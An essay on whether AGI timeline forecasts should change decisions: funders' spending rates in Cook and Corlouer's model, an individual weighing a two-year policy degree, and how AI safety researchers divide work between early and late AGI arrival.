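A funder gets the 35 percent gain only if they change their mind, so the value of information also depends on how likely that is. A funder who is 99 percent sure of the short timeline should expect at most about a 1 percent chance that research will leave them 99 percent sure of the other one, because if they expected their view to shift on average, they should have shifted it already. The expected gain is therefore at most about 1 percent of 35 percent, or 0.35 percent. Cook also says that research on timelines is most valuable to people whose views are easily changed.

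An undecided funder has more to gain from forecasts, and Cook's figures put an upper limit on that gain. If the short and medium timelines are equally likely, the path for the short one averages 0.170 and the path for the medium one 0.175. Learning which timeline was right before choosing a path would raise the average to 0.1925, an improvement of 10 percent. The actual gain could be smaller, because a compromise path might already do better than 0.175. In the capacity version the upper limit is about 6 percent. The headline gains are larger in that version, but the patient path does fairly well under both timelines, so an undecided community can follow it.

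Real research would not settle the question completely. In one of Cook's examples, someone has 60 percent credence in the short timeline. Further thought has a 25 percent chance of leaving that credence unchanged, a 25 percent chance of lowering it to 20 percent and a 50 percent chance of raising it to 80 percent. If a funder in this position could choose only between the two paths in the table, it would start on the short-timeline path and switch only if its credence fell to 20 percent. The further thought would raise its expected *U* from 0.179 to 0.186, or about 4 percent.

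In one run of the original model, where the funder started with $4 billion, 10 percent more capital raised utility by 4.7 percent. By that very rough conversion, a 4 percent gain from further research would be worth about as much as another $300 million, far more than a few researchers cost. The funder would be right to pay for the research even though it would probably change nothing.

### Why the advice to spend more did not depend on the date

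All these numbers rest on guesses. The model has about 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each, and sometimes only that long. The $4 billion guess proved wrong within weeks. It was a share of the wealth committed to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and more than half of that wealth belonged to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, between the two posts. In the original model, losing half the capital cut utility by 31 percent, about as much as a severe mistake about the timeline.

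A reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2 percent a year was much too high for the risk of catastrophes unrelated to AI, and a lower discount would favor saving. The same reader asked whether the capacity version refuted itself, because in it the community crunches hardest after the single most likely date for AGI. Cook and Corlouer's reason was that waiting is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI declines. This makes the result less odd, but it depends on capacity continuing to grow by at least 20 percent a year.

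*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* uses a rival model and recommends much slower spending, at about 3 percent of a donor's capital a year once the median date for AGI is within a few decades. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses the same model and finds that the best rate stays below 5 percent even with an aggressive timeline. One important difference is that donors in this model can do good with whatever they have left after AGI arrives safely. Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value, so their funder has less reason to save. The choice between the two models therefore depends partly on how much good a charitable dollar will do in a world with safe AGI. If that world is very rich, the dollar may do almost no good, which supports Cook and Corlouer's faster schedule.

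Cook and Corlouer found the following average spending rates for the years up to 2030, as approximate shares of capital:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent. Every rate in the table is higher than that, so a funder who accepted the model should have spent more whichever date it believed. For someone with a median of 2040 and medium difficulty, the best path was 15 percent better than even a steady 4 percent a year. Cook notes that the largest gains from better timeline forecasts were about as large as the gain from correcting the spending rate, which required no new forecast.

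The date did matter a great deal for how much more to spend. Raising spending from 3 percent to 12 is a large expansion, while raising it to 30 means using up most of the fund within a few years. But a funder that began raising its spending in 2022 could have put off choosing between those rates until it had passed about 10 percent, and by then it would have had newer forecasts.

The case for even a modest increase was weaker than the table suggests. Cook later ran a simulation that drew nearly all the parameters at random from wide ranges, to find simple spending rules that did well across them. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, not far above what funders were spending. Cook also expected accurate timelines to be worth less under this approach.

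The model leaves out outside researchers and any way for the funder to delay AGI, and including either could change the answer. Cook and Corlouer consider the lack of outside researchers the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. If universities and companies would solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. As for delaying AGI, Cook and Corlouer thought in 2022 that any delay would be too small to make much difference, at least for early AGI dates. A funder who disagrees would put more into influence and treat the timeline partly as something to change.

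In one extension of the model, the funder learns for certain that AGI is six months away and can spend 10 percent of its money in that time. Its utility is then 36 percent higher than with no warning. With a year's notice and 20 percent of its money to spend, its utility is 56 percent higher. Both gains are larger than the gain from correcting a completely mistaken view of the timeline in the capital version, even though Cook and Corlouer assume that last-minute money buys little research. The gains are generous because they compare certainty with no warning at all. Still, in this model a late, reliable warning helps more than choosing correctly, years in advance, between 2027 and 2039, provided the funder has kept some money and has a plan for it.

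### Expensive projects and slow projects

Cook's funder can adjust its spending gradually, but some projects require one large payment, and a modest change in the forecast can determine whether to fund them at all. The researcher Carl Shulman made this point in a reply to Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time. Brundage had argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022) that most of the actions worth taking are the same across any reasonable range of dates.

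Shulman answered that some interventions could use up nearly all of the effective altruism movement's money. Funding an AI company at the frontier, buying into chip production and spending on US politics could each absorb billions of dollars a year. If the result of such a project is useful only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the chance that the result will be used, and therefore the amount worth paying for it.

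Suppose, using invented figures, that a project costs $1 billion and would do $6 billion worth of good if AGI came within ten years, but none otherwise. If the probability of AGI in that time is 10 percent, the expected benefit is $600 million and the funder should refuse. If it is 20 percent, the expected benefit is $1.2 billion and the funder should pay. The decision changes at about 17 percent. A move from 30 to 60 percent would also double the expected benefit, but it wouldn't change the decision. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for projects whose cost is close to their expected benefit.

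Brundage accepted that this was a prominent but partial exception. Backing a preferred AI company could also make sense on longer timelines, because the company might shape norms and public attitudes in the meantime. If backing one was a bad idea, Brundage thought the reason would probably be something other than timing, such as the risk of worsening competition between companies.

Another comment in the same exchange applies to slow projects in any field. A technology that needs 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to someone whose median for AGI is 20 years away, because AGI will probably arrive first and may make the technology unnecessary. This discount grows quickly as timelines shorten. In 2022, a project due to deliver results in 2041 had slightly less than an even chance of doing so before AGI on Cook's medium timeline, but only a 25 percent chance on an even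 mix of the two timelines. The same change of view had a much smaller effect on the funder's spending path. Discounting the project by these chances assumes that it loses all its value when AGI arrives, which is reasonable for a better solar panel but doubtful for an institution that will help govern AGI.

Delaying slow projects also has a downside. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building up AI safety research in China. This work would be more valuable if AGI were far off, but it will take so long that a funder who waits to find out whether AGI is far off may start too late.

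### What has happened since 2022

Both of Cook's candidate timelines still have defenders: Lifland and colleagues are close to the early date, and Erdil is close to the late one. But opinion has shifted toward the early date. Cook took the 2039 timeline from the Metaculus median, which has since moved to 2030, also the median of Cook's even split between the two timelines.

Forecasters became more confident of an early date because AI improved so fast, even though the passage of time alone should have made them less confident. Under the short timeline, AGI had close to a 50 percent chance of arriving by now, and under the medium one perhaps 10 percent. By strict definitions it has not arrived. On that evidence alone, a funder who split its credence evenly between the two in 2022 should have reduced its credence in the short timeline to about 36 percent.

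The choice between spending and saving has also become starker. In 2022, AGI was about five years away on one view and 17 on the other. Now it is about one year away on the first view and 13 on the second. If the early date is right, saving is almost pointless, but new organizations would also have very little time to turn money into results.

Spending has risen sharply. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Cook and Corlouer assumed it had provided two-thirds of the field's money. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Commitments can cover several years, so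 these figures are not strictly comparable with yearly spending, and calculating a spending rate would also require knowing the funder's capital. But $1 billion is a quarter of all the money that Cook and Corlouer thought was available for AI risk in 2022.

Oehlsen's first reason for the increase is that transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected, though she adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if it arrives much later. One Coefficient team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of possible arrival dates. Her second reason is that Coefficient expects many new donors. Organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well, so Coefficient wants to build them up before the new money arrives.

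Coefficient Giving has sped up its giving to global health too. In July, it named shorter timelines as one reason, because safe transformative AI could make the world rich enough to need less aid. When it committed another $3.5 billion on November 30, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) gave two reasons unrelated to AI timelines: more donors are coming, and grantees need time to grow. The foundation behind most of the money had also long wanted to spend faster. Coefficient would therefore probably have increased its AI grants somewhat even if its timelines had stayed the same. Outsiders can't tell how much of the actual increase came from the change in timelines.

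A forecast can't speed up a funder that lacks the staff to spend the money. Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its work. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A funder in this position that learns AGI is coming sooner can do little except hire faster and simplify its approvals, and Coefficient is already doing both. One $10 million grant this year took 12 days from the first conversation to approval.

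Much more money may be coming. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Anthropic went public in November. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

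Cook and Corlouer's model treats investment returns and the date of AGI as unrelated, which describes these donors poorly. Shares in AI companies will probably rise fastest if AI advances quickly, so their owners may be richest when they have the least time left to give. If AGI comes early, waiting has a better return than usual for these donors, but only if somebody has already built organizations that can use the money in time.

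## A person deciding whether to take a two-year degree first

A person who wants to work on AI risk can learn skills before starting work, much as a foundation can invest its money before spending it. A degree may make every later year of work more useful, but the years it takes could turn out to be when work on AI risk matters most. A foundation can also raise its spending gradually, whereas a person usually has to choose between enrolling and starting work.

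Trevor Levin works through such a choice in *Timelines to what?* (2026), an essay in Coefficient Giving's newsletter. Someone is considering a master's degree in public policy that would run from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40 percent more effective in each year of a policy career until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their résumé would matter more. Levin counts the two years of study as lost and assumes the person would otherwise be equally effective every year.

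### A median is not a deadline

A tempting way to decide is to count the working years before the median date for transformative AI. If the median is the end of 2033, someone who starts work immediately has seven years. Someone who takes the degree first has five, each worth 1.4 years of work without it, so the two options are equal by this method.

The same arithmetic works for any kind of training. If it takes *k* years and raises yearly impact by a fraction *b*, the person needs *k*(1 + *b*)/*b* years to break even, including the training itself. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, discusses such a case in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says that a year of training that makes someone 20 percent more productive makes up for the lost time in four or five years, so it is worthwhile even for a person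 with a five-year horizon. By the formula, breaking even takes six years in all, so that person would have slightly less impact by training. But Todd also thinks many people can gain more than 20 percent, for instance by retraining in machine learning. With a 50 percent gain, a person who trains for a year breaks even after three years.

Treating a median forecast as a deadline exaggerates how much the date matters. Earlier this year, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top human experts was 2030. If the deadline is the end of 2030, the person has four years of work without the degree and the equivalent of 2.8 with it, so the degree reduces their impact by 30 percent.

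Using Kokotajlo's full distribution gives a much closer result. If his probability for each presidential term is spread evenly over that term, the person can expect to work about 1.6 years in 2027 and 2028 before AI arrives, and another 3.4 between 2029 and 2036. Taking the degree gives up the 1.6 years and adds 40 percent of 3.4, or about 1.4. This is only 6 percent worse than skipping the degree, because the degree would still be useful if AI arrived after his median. On Ord's broader distribution, the person can expect about 1.9 and 5.8 years, and taking the degree is 6 percent better. The two forecasts, whose medians are eight years apart, therefore favor opposite choices, but following the wrong one would make very little difference. Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates earlier, which counts further against the degree.

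Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, often meets people who treat the median as a deadline. Some tell her that a PhD is obviously ruled out. Others drop a project that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one. The faster project is usually worse even over the shorter period, since otherwise they would have chosen it first. They forget that the slower project would do some good in 2027 and 2028 and might well peak in time. Elmore adds that PhD students can be useful before they graduate, and that she organized students at Harvard during her own PhD. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay had also often heard otherwise careful reasoners talk as though the median were the whole estimate.

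Ord made a similar mistake. After *The Precipice*, his book on the biggest risks to humanity, he thought there was no time to write another. He now points out in the Forethought essay that another book would keep about 80 percent of its expected value, because a book needs about five years to have a real effect and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

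### When the important decisions get made

These calculations treat work as worthless once transformative AI arrives. Levin thinks this is wrong because people will make many of the most important decisions about AI around that time or later, including how to use its abilities if they avoid the worst outcomes. He proposes that timelines show, by default, when those decisions will come rather than when AI will reach some level of ability.

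A period's decision importance is the share of all the important choices about AI that people will make in that period. Levin's example uses rough shares that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, endorsed in conversation. Levin multiplies each share by leverage, which is how much good a given amount of effort does if the milestone arrives in that period.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Importance × leverage, rescaled to 100% | Yearly impact with the degree |
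| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 0 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1.4 |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 1 |

Counting only decision importance, a person who takes the degree loses the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40 percent of the 45 points from 2029 to 2036, which is 18, for a total of 103 instead of 100. Levin says the degree wins "more decisively" here than it does with a distribution of dates for transformative AI, but a 3 percent advantage is still small.

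With leverage included, taking the degree is clearly worse, by about 0.74 to 1. It still adds 18 points before rescaling, but the two years of study now subtract 45. The degree becomes the worse choice when leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times leverage from 2029 to 2036, since 1.2 × 15 (the points lost to study before leverage) = 18. Leverage after 2036 affects the size of the gap but not which choice is better, because the degree makes no difference by then.

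The result therefore depends mostly on Levin's figure of 3, and he says his multipliers may be totally wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024. He assigns higher leverage to the years before 2029 because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to tell which companies and leaders will matter, though Forethought disputes that an early arrival clearly means more leverage. For a person who isn't sure, wrongly skipping the degree loses 3 points out of 100 if leverage is equal in every period, while wrongly taking it loses 26 if Levin's multipliers are right.

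The date can matter just as much for people with more extreme timelines. Here is how the degree changes total impact under Greenblatt's shares and under two invented sets, one for someone who expects the important decisions early and one for someone who expects them late.

| Decision importance before 2029 / 2029 to 2036 / later | Equal leverage | Levin's leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36% / 24% / 40% | −26% | −68% |
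| 15% / 45% / 40% | +3% | −26% |
| 5% / 35% / 60% | +9% | −1% |

Someone in the top row should skip the degree whatever they believe about leverage. For people in the other two rows, the choice depends on their guess about leverage. Under Levin's multipliers, even the person with late timelines gets no benefit from the degree, partly because Levin assumes the degree's effects end in 2036, before most of the decisions that person cares about. Ord similarly observes in the Forethought essay that the extra value of working while the field is still neglected sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

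### Whether "important decisions" are clearer than AGI

Levin's proposal avoids the argument about whether AGI has already arrived, but it also changes the answer. By Levin's account, Greenblatt gives roughly a 50 percent chance that full automation of AI research will come by March 2031. His decision importance doesn't reach its halfway point until the end of 2034, if it is spread evenly within each period. A student planning around the first date would feel much more hurried than one planning around the second.

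But much of the vagueness is now in the word "important", which depends on values as well as forecasts. Two people could agree on every forecast about AI and still weight the years differently. One who worries only about AI taking over would give most of the weight to the years around the automation of AI research, while one who also cares about how people use AI afterward would give more to later decades. With equal leverage and 40 percent of decision importance after 2036, taking the degree first is better only if less than about 17 percent falls before 2029. Greenblatt puts that share at 15 percent, so a small difference in values could reverse the advice.

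The share of important decisions made in a given period is also harder to check than a date for AGI. If AI research is still not fully automated in 2035, forecasters will know that it was not automated by March 2031. But nobody will ever be able to show that the years before 2029 contained 10 or 20 percent of the important decisions rather than 15.

There is also a risk of counting leverage twice. People may call a decision important because a great deal depends on it or because they can still influence it, which is leverage. Someone who gives 2027 and 2028 extra weight because outsiders can still affect what happens, and then multiplies by 3 for the same reason, will be too quick to reject the degree. Levin separates the two ideas, but people giving rough percentages in conversation may not.

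The best remedy is probably to name the decisions one hopes to influence. For a policy student, these might be a law on reporting dangerous AI capabilities, a treaty between the United States and China, and the rules for handing AI research over to AI systems. The student can estimate which administration will settle each one, and events will later show whether the estimate was right. Levin's four-year periods roughly follow presidential terms because policy careers often follow them. The student still has to judge how much each decision matters, but that judgment depends on values, and no definition of AGI could replace it.

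In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Todd defines a person's timeline as the years in which they can have the most impact. For someone focused on AI, he expects these to be the years just before and after AGI, though they could continue for another 10 or 15 years if change is slow. He thinks everyone should plan over at least five or ten years.

### Tenfold gains, and studying later

The degree in Levin's example is a modest investment. Todd, replying to Elmore, agreed that people should look for plans that work on many timelines, and said that building skills, an organization or a movement can increase a person's leverage about tenfold. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, he said that someone who has spent ten years rising through government to an influential position might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help as a new graduate.

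If that is right, a slow route can achieve more even on Levin's multipliers. Take someone who achieves nothing from 2027 to 2036 and is then ten times as effective. The last period has only 13 percent of the combined weight, but this person still scores 130 points, compared with 100 for someone who works at the ordinary level throughout. To break even, they would have to become nearly eight times as effective. Todd's tenfold figure is a rough guess about people who did reach influential positions. If someone has a 1 in 3 chance of getting there and otherwise stays as effective as they were at the start, their average gain is only fourfold.

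A person rising through government is already working, so Todd's argument supports a long career more than it supports a degree, unless employers require the degree.

Todd also argues that people at different career stages should plan for different dates. He considers three possibilities: AI that can do AI research within a couple of years, AI that can do so in the early 2030s, or a plateau that might last decades. As people gain experience, they become more able to help, but the leverage of the work falls as more people join in. A tenfold gain in ability over ten years is about 26 percent a year. Levin's multiplier falls from 3 to 1 over roughly five years, or about 20 percent a year, so the two changes almost cancel out for a fast-rising graduate. An established professional who improves by 5 percent a year loses much more by waiting. Todd therefore advises younger people to lean toward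 planning for the early 2030s and says that established people can concentrate on the earliest possibility.

The person in Levin's example could also work in 2027 and 2028 and take the degree in 2029 and 2030. Assume that importance is spread evenly within each period and that the degree is just as useful two years later.

| | Equal leverage | Levin's leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No degree | 100 | 100 |
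| Degree in 2027 and 2028 | 103 | 74 |
| Degree in 2029 and 2030 | 100.5 | 100.5 |

Studying later is close to a robust action because it is never more than about 2.5 points worse than the best choice and it avoids the large loss. By 2029 the person will also know whether AI has taken over AI research, and can give up the plan if it has. A better timeline forecast today is therefore worth little to someone who can postpone the degree. It is worth more to a student whose offer of a place will expire, or who would find it hard to leave a job and return to school. Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and expects not to go back.

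### What students and career changers have done

Career advice has followed the forecasts. In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its strategy toward AGI, which it thought could plausibly arrive within several years, before laws and norms were settled. A year later it was advising people both to hurry and to think beyond the earliest dates. In a summary of the May interview, Qureshi, who conducted it, writes that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, but the same page links to a guide on getting into AI safety in three months. These two pieces of advice are compatible because three months of preparation that adds 20 percent to a person's impact breaks even after a year and a half. That makes it worthwhile on almost any timeline, and it doesn't rule out a degree later.

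Todd almost wishes he had started working on AI around 2016, when 80,000 Hours told readers it was a good time to do so. He kept building the effective altruism movement instead. Many who took the advice now have senior jobs in nonprofits, safety teams and governments, he told 80,000 Hours. But they had ten years to reach those jobs, which someone starting in 2027 can't count on.

Many newcomers now take short fellowships. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that roughly 80 percent were working in AI safety. Clay describes the figure as a rough indication, produced quickly from LinkedIn profiles and personal judgment. People who stay in the field may also be more likely to list the fellowship, and Clay did not compare the alumni with people who had taken degrees. Some fellows also attend graduate school.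 *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 22 percent of one group from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, were pursuing a PhD in December 2024. So not everyone in the field thinks a PhD is ruled out, although forecasts have moved earlier since then.

A few students have left university because of concerns about AGI. Futurism describes Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return. In the same article, Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had helped run the university's AI safety club, says that if AI is about to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year of college is subtracted from that career. In Levin's calculation, this lost time is the downside of studying. Whether to leave also depends on how much the degree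 would add to the remaining years, and on whether the university would let the student come back.

Larger surveys have covered AI and jobs. In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed about 3,800 American college students through an opt-in online panel, and 16 percent said they had already changed their major or field of study because of AI. In Britain, Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* reports a survey in which 13 percent of students had changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10 percent a year earlier. Employers, however, described less drastic changes to entry-level jobs than students feared. Neither figure counts people who gave up a degree because they expected AGI to arrive first. The evidence that people make that mistake is still mostly anecdotal, from advisers such as Elmore and individual cases like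 Blair's.

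## Researchers dividing safety work between early and late arrival

A research field can pursue several plans at once, but it still has to decide how many people should work on safety measures that could be ready within a year or two, and how many on ideas that may need a decade. Much of this work is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, claimed that timelines are mostly irrelevant to choosing what to study.

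### The same advice for 10 years or 100

Wentworth estimated that engineers would need about 18 months to turn the best alignment idea available at any given time into working software, run basic tests and deploy it. He thought six months was more likely but allowed for overruns. If AI progress is going to take off within 18 months, he argued, researchers should implement the best idea they have. If they have longer, whether 10 years, 30 or 100, they should look for a better idea by building up basic understanding and running whichever experiments teach them the most.

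Training people takes longer than writing software, so Wentworth put the cutoff for recruitment at about five years. A research group with more time than that can take on a brilliant beginner who needs several years of study. Otherwise it should hire an experienced person who can contribute now but may already be near the limit of their ability.

Wentworth was in effect claiming that long-term research is a good choice for any arrival date after the cutoff. If so, a forecast that moves the date from 2040 to 2060 doesn't help someone choose a research topic.

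One reader asked why the 18-month deployment gap didn't make timelines more important, since paying engineers to build the best current idea into commercial models might be vital if AGI is close but a waste if it is decades away. Wentworth agreed that timelines matter if there is a substantial chance of takeoff within about 18 months, but most forecasters in 2022 confidently ruled that out. If deployment took five years instead, he would care about the chance of takeoff within five years, but still hardly care whether it was 30 years away or 100.

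A stronger reply was that the date is a clue to what kind of AI will come first. AGI that arrives within ten years will probably resemble today's systems, which use a neural-network design called the transformer. If AGI takes 30 years, it may use a design not yet invented. Methods for interpreting transformers might fail completely on a different design, so a researcher who expects a late date has less reason to work on them. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal but thought people should study that question directly, because the design influences the date and the date doesn't influence the design. Another reader countered that the date can influence the design. If the world permanently lost the ability to make chips, the delay to AGI would give researchers time to invent designs that need less computing power.

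The direction of causation matters less here than Wentworth suggested. A forecast is valuable if it predicts whatever the decision depends on, whether or not one causes the other. A falling barometer, for example, doesn't cause a storm but is still a good reason to stay in port. Wentworth is right that forecasting the design directly would be more useful. But one commenter warned that studying which design will win could give AI developers ideas for improving their systems, and forecasting dates probably carries less of that risk.

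Readers also objected that some research, such as work on what makes something an agent with goals of its own, produces useful results only after many years. Wentworth expected the important theoretical progress to come from problems that hold up many approaches at once, so that each partial solution helps somebody fairly soon. His own work on abstraction grew out of questions about agents, and he thought it might also help people interpret current AI. People disagree about whether most theoretical work can help this soon, and the answer affects how much theorists lose if AI comes early.

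Wentworth's exception now applies. Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably take over AI research before June 2028, eighteen months from now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they go a little too far but puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at not far below 50 percent. A researcher who ignored timelines in 2022 because of Wentworth's argument should, by the same argument, pay attention to them now.

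### Why the next three years matter more than the median

Ryan Greenblatt thinks it makes little difference to what people should do whether their median forecast is 6 or 15 years away. But he thinks they should change their strategy substantially if the chance of full automation of AI research within three years rises from 20 to 50 percent.

A nine-year change in the median may be no bigger than a 30-percentage-point change in the chance of early arrival. If AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, a median of 15 years implies a 13 percent chance of arrival within three years, and a median of 6 years implies 29 percent. If "early" in the two-project example means within three years, both chances are below the 37.5 percent at which the urgent project becomes better, so the slow project is better under either median. The slow project is also better at Greenblatt's 20 percent, but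 the urgent one is better at 50 percent.

A whole field can shift people gradually, so its loss from a wrong estimate is smaller. Suppose each project helps only if AI comes early or only if it comes late, and every doubling of the effort on either case adds the same benefit in that case. The best division then matches the probabilities: if early arrival has a 20 percent chance, 20 percent of researchers should prepare for it. If the chance is really *p* but the field assigns a share *q* of its people to early arrival, it does only as well as a correctly divided field whose size is this fraction of its own:

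(*q*/*p*)^*p* · ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))^(1 − *p*)

| Old estimate of arrival within three years | New estimate | Effort wasted by keeping the old division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 50% | 2% |
| 13% (median 15 years away) | 29% (median 6 years away) | 9% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |

Under these invented assumptions, ignoring Greenblatt's 30-point change is as bad as losing a fifth of the field's researchers, and more than twice as bad as ignoring the nine-year change in the median. Some work is useful whether transformative AI arrives early or late, so all three actual losses would be smaller.

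Greenblatt's estimate has moved partway along that range. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent to slightly under 30, mainly because AI systems had completed software projects that would take people months or years, when the systems could easily check their own work. He calls his guesses unstable, and he had moved back toward later dates in the week before he published. A field can tolerate some of that instability, because planning for 20 percent when 30 is right wastes about 3 percent of its effort.

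The definition of powerful AI matters more when the expected date is closer. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple their median time to arrival. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25 percent. Greenblatt sets the limit at about 5 percent. The chance of arrival by a fixed date may depend less on the definition. Greenblatt gives full automation a 26 percent chance by the end of 2028, and gives a 30 percent chance to a weaker milestone, when a company would do better to fire its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020.

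In November, Erdil and Kokotajlo gave Patel probabilities that almost match the two ends of Greenblatt's range, although they were discussing AI more competent than any human expert. They called the gap between their probabilities modest, but by Greenblatt's standard it is big enough to change what a research field does.

Greenblatt also advises people not to spend much time settling disagreements about timelines unless the chance of very early arrival seems large, such as more than 25 percent within two years, in which case it is worth arguing hard. He acknowledges that this rule could fail if one sudden algorithmic advance could set off very fast progress. Nobody may be that confident of early arrival until it is too late, so it would be better to argue for preparing regardless of when transformative AI will arrive.

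### How much good the same effort does at different dates

How a field should divide its work depends on how much the same effort could achieve in each scenario, as well as how likely each scenario is. In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought compared leverage in three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies develops transformative AI first. Better software drives most of the acceleration, governments have barely begun to use AI, and no binding international agreement exists. By 2035, China may be ahead and other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, but society will have had a decade to get used to AI at about the current level. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Taylor and MacAskill expect progress after automation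 to be slower in the later scenarios, which would give institutions more time to respond.

They separate two ways of doing good:

benefit of preventing takeover = reduction in the risk of an AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

benefit of improving what follows = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Preventing a takeover does less good if the future it saves would have gone badly for other reasons. The first line accounts for this, but people often forget it when they say early scenarios have the most leverage. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that everything above it in this table went well. Taylor's figures come first.

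| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and bargain fairly over different values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
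| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

For 2045, their note gives products of 0.14 and 0.043, but the numbers shown here are the products of the estimates it lists. MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about every date, but this doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends only on ratios. The future is worth about 1.3 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates, and about 1.5 times as much by MacAskill's. The authors summarize this as 30 to 50 percent more.

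Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. If 1 stands for the value of a nearly ideal future, this is worth 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027 on Taylor's figures. To do as much good in the 2027 scenario, the researcher would have to reduce the risk by 0.0027 / 0.21, or about 1.3 points. On MacAskill's figures, the required reduction is 0.00068 / 0.044, or about 1.5 points. Someone who could achieve two points in 2027 and one in 2035 would therefore do more good in the 2027 scenario.

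Taylor and MacAskill reach different conclusions for different goals and resources:

| Goal | Resource | Scenario with the most leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing takeover | Work by well-informed people who can start now | 2027 |
| Preventing takeover | Money | Around 2035 |
| Improving what follows | Any | 2045, tentatively |

Experienced researchers and policy specialists have an advantage if AI arrives early, because few others could become useful in time. Funders could not spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, but later they might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and remain under human control. The AI safety community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight years. The main reason for people working on what happens after AI arrives to focus on late arrival is that the world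 is then more likely to avoid a takeover. However, the safety community has influence through its close ties to today's leading companies, and it might lose that influence if a government or a Chinese company took the lead.

The inputs are very uncertain. Taylor describes several of the numbers as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the chance that people would reflect and bargain well. That row and the one on good values account for most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027. Without them, the ratio would be 1.04 for Taylor and 1.06 for MacAskill. Before the exercise, both thought the future would probably be best if AI came late, and they say that on another day they could easily have found 2027 best. They don't estimate how much takeover risk anyone could remove in each scenario, although their advice to people who can start now depends on it. They consider the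 general point about the value of the future more important than the numbers.

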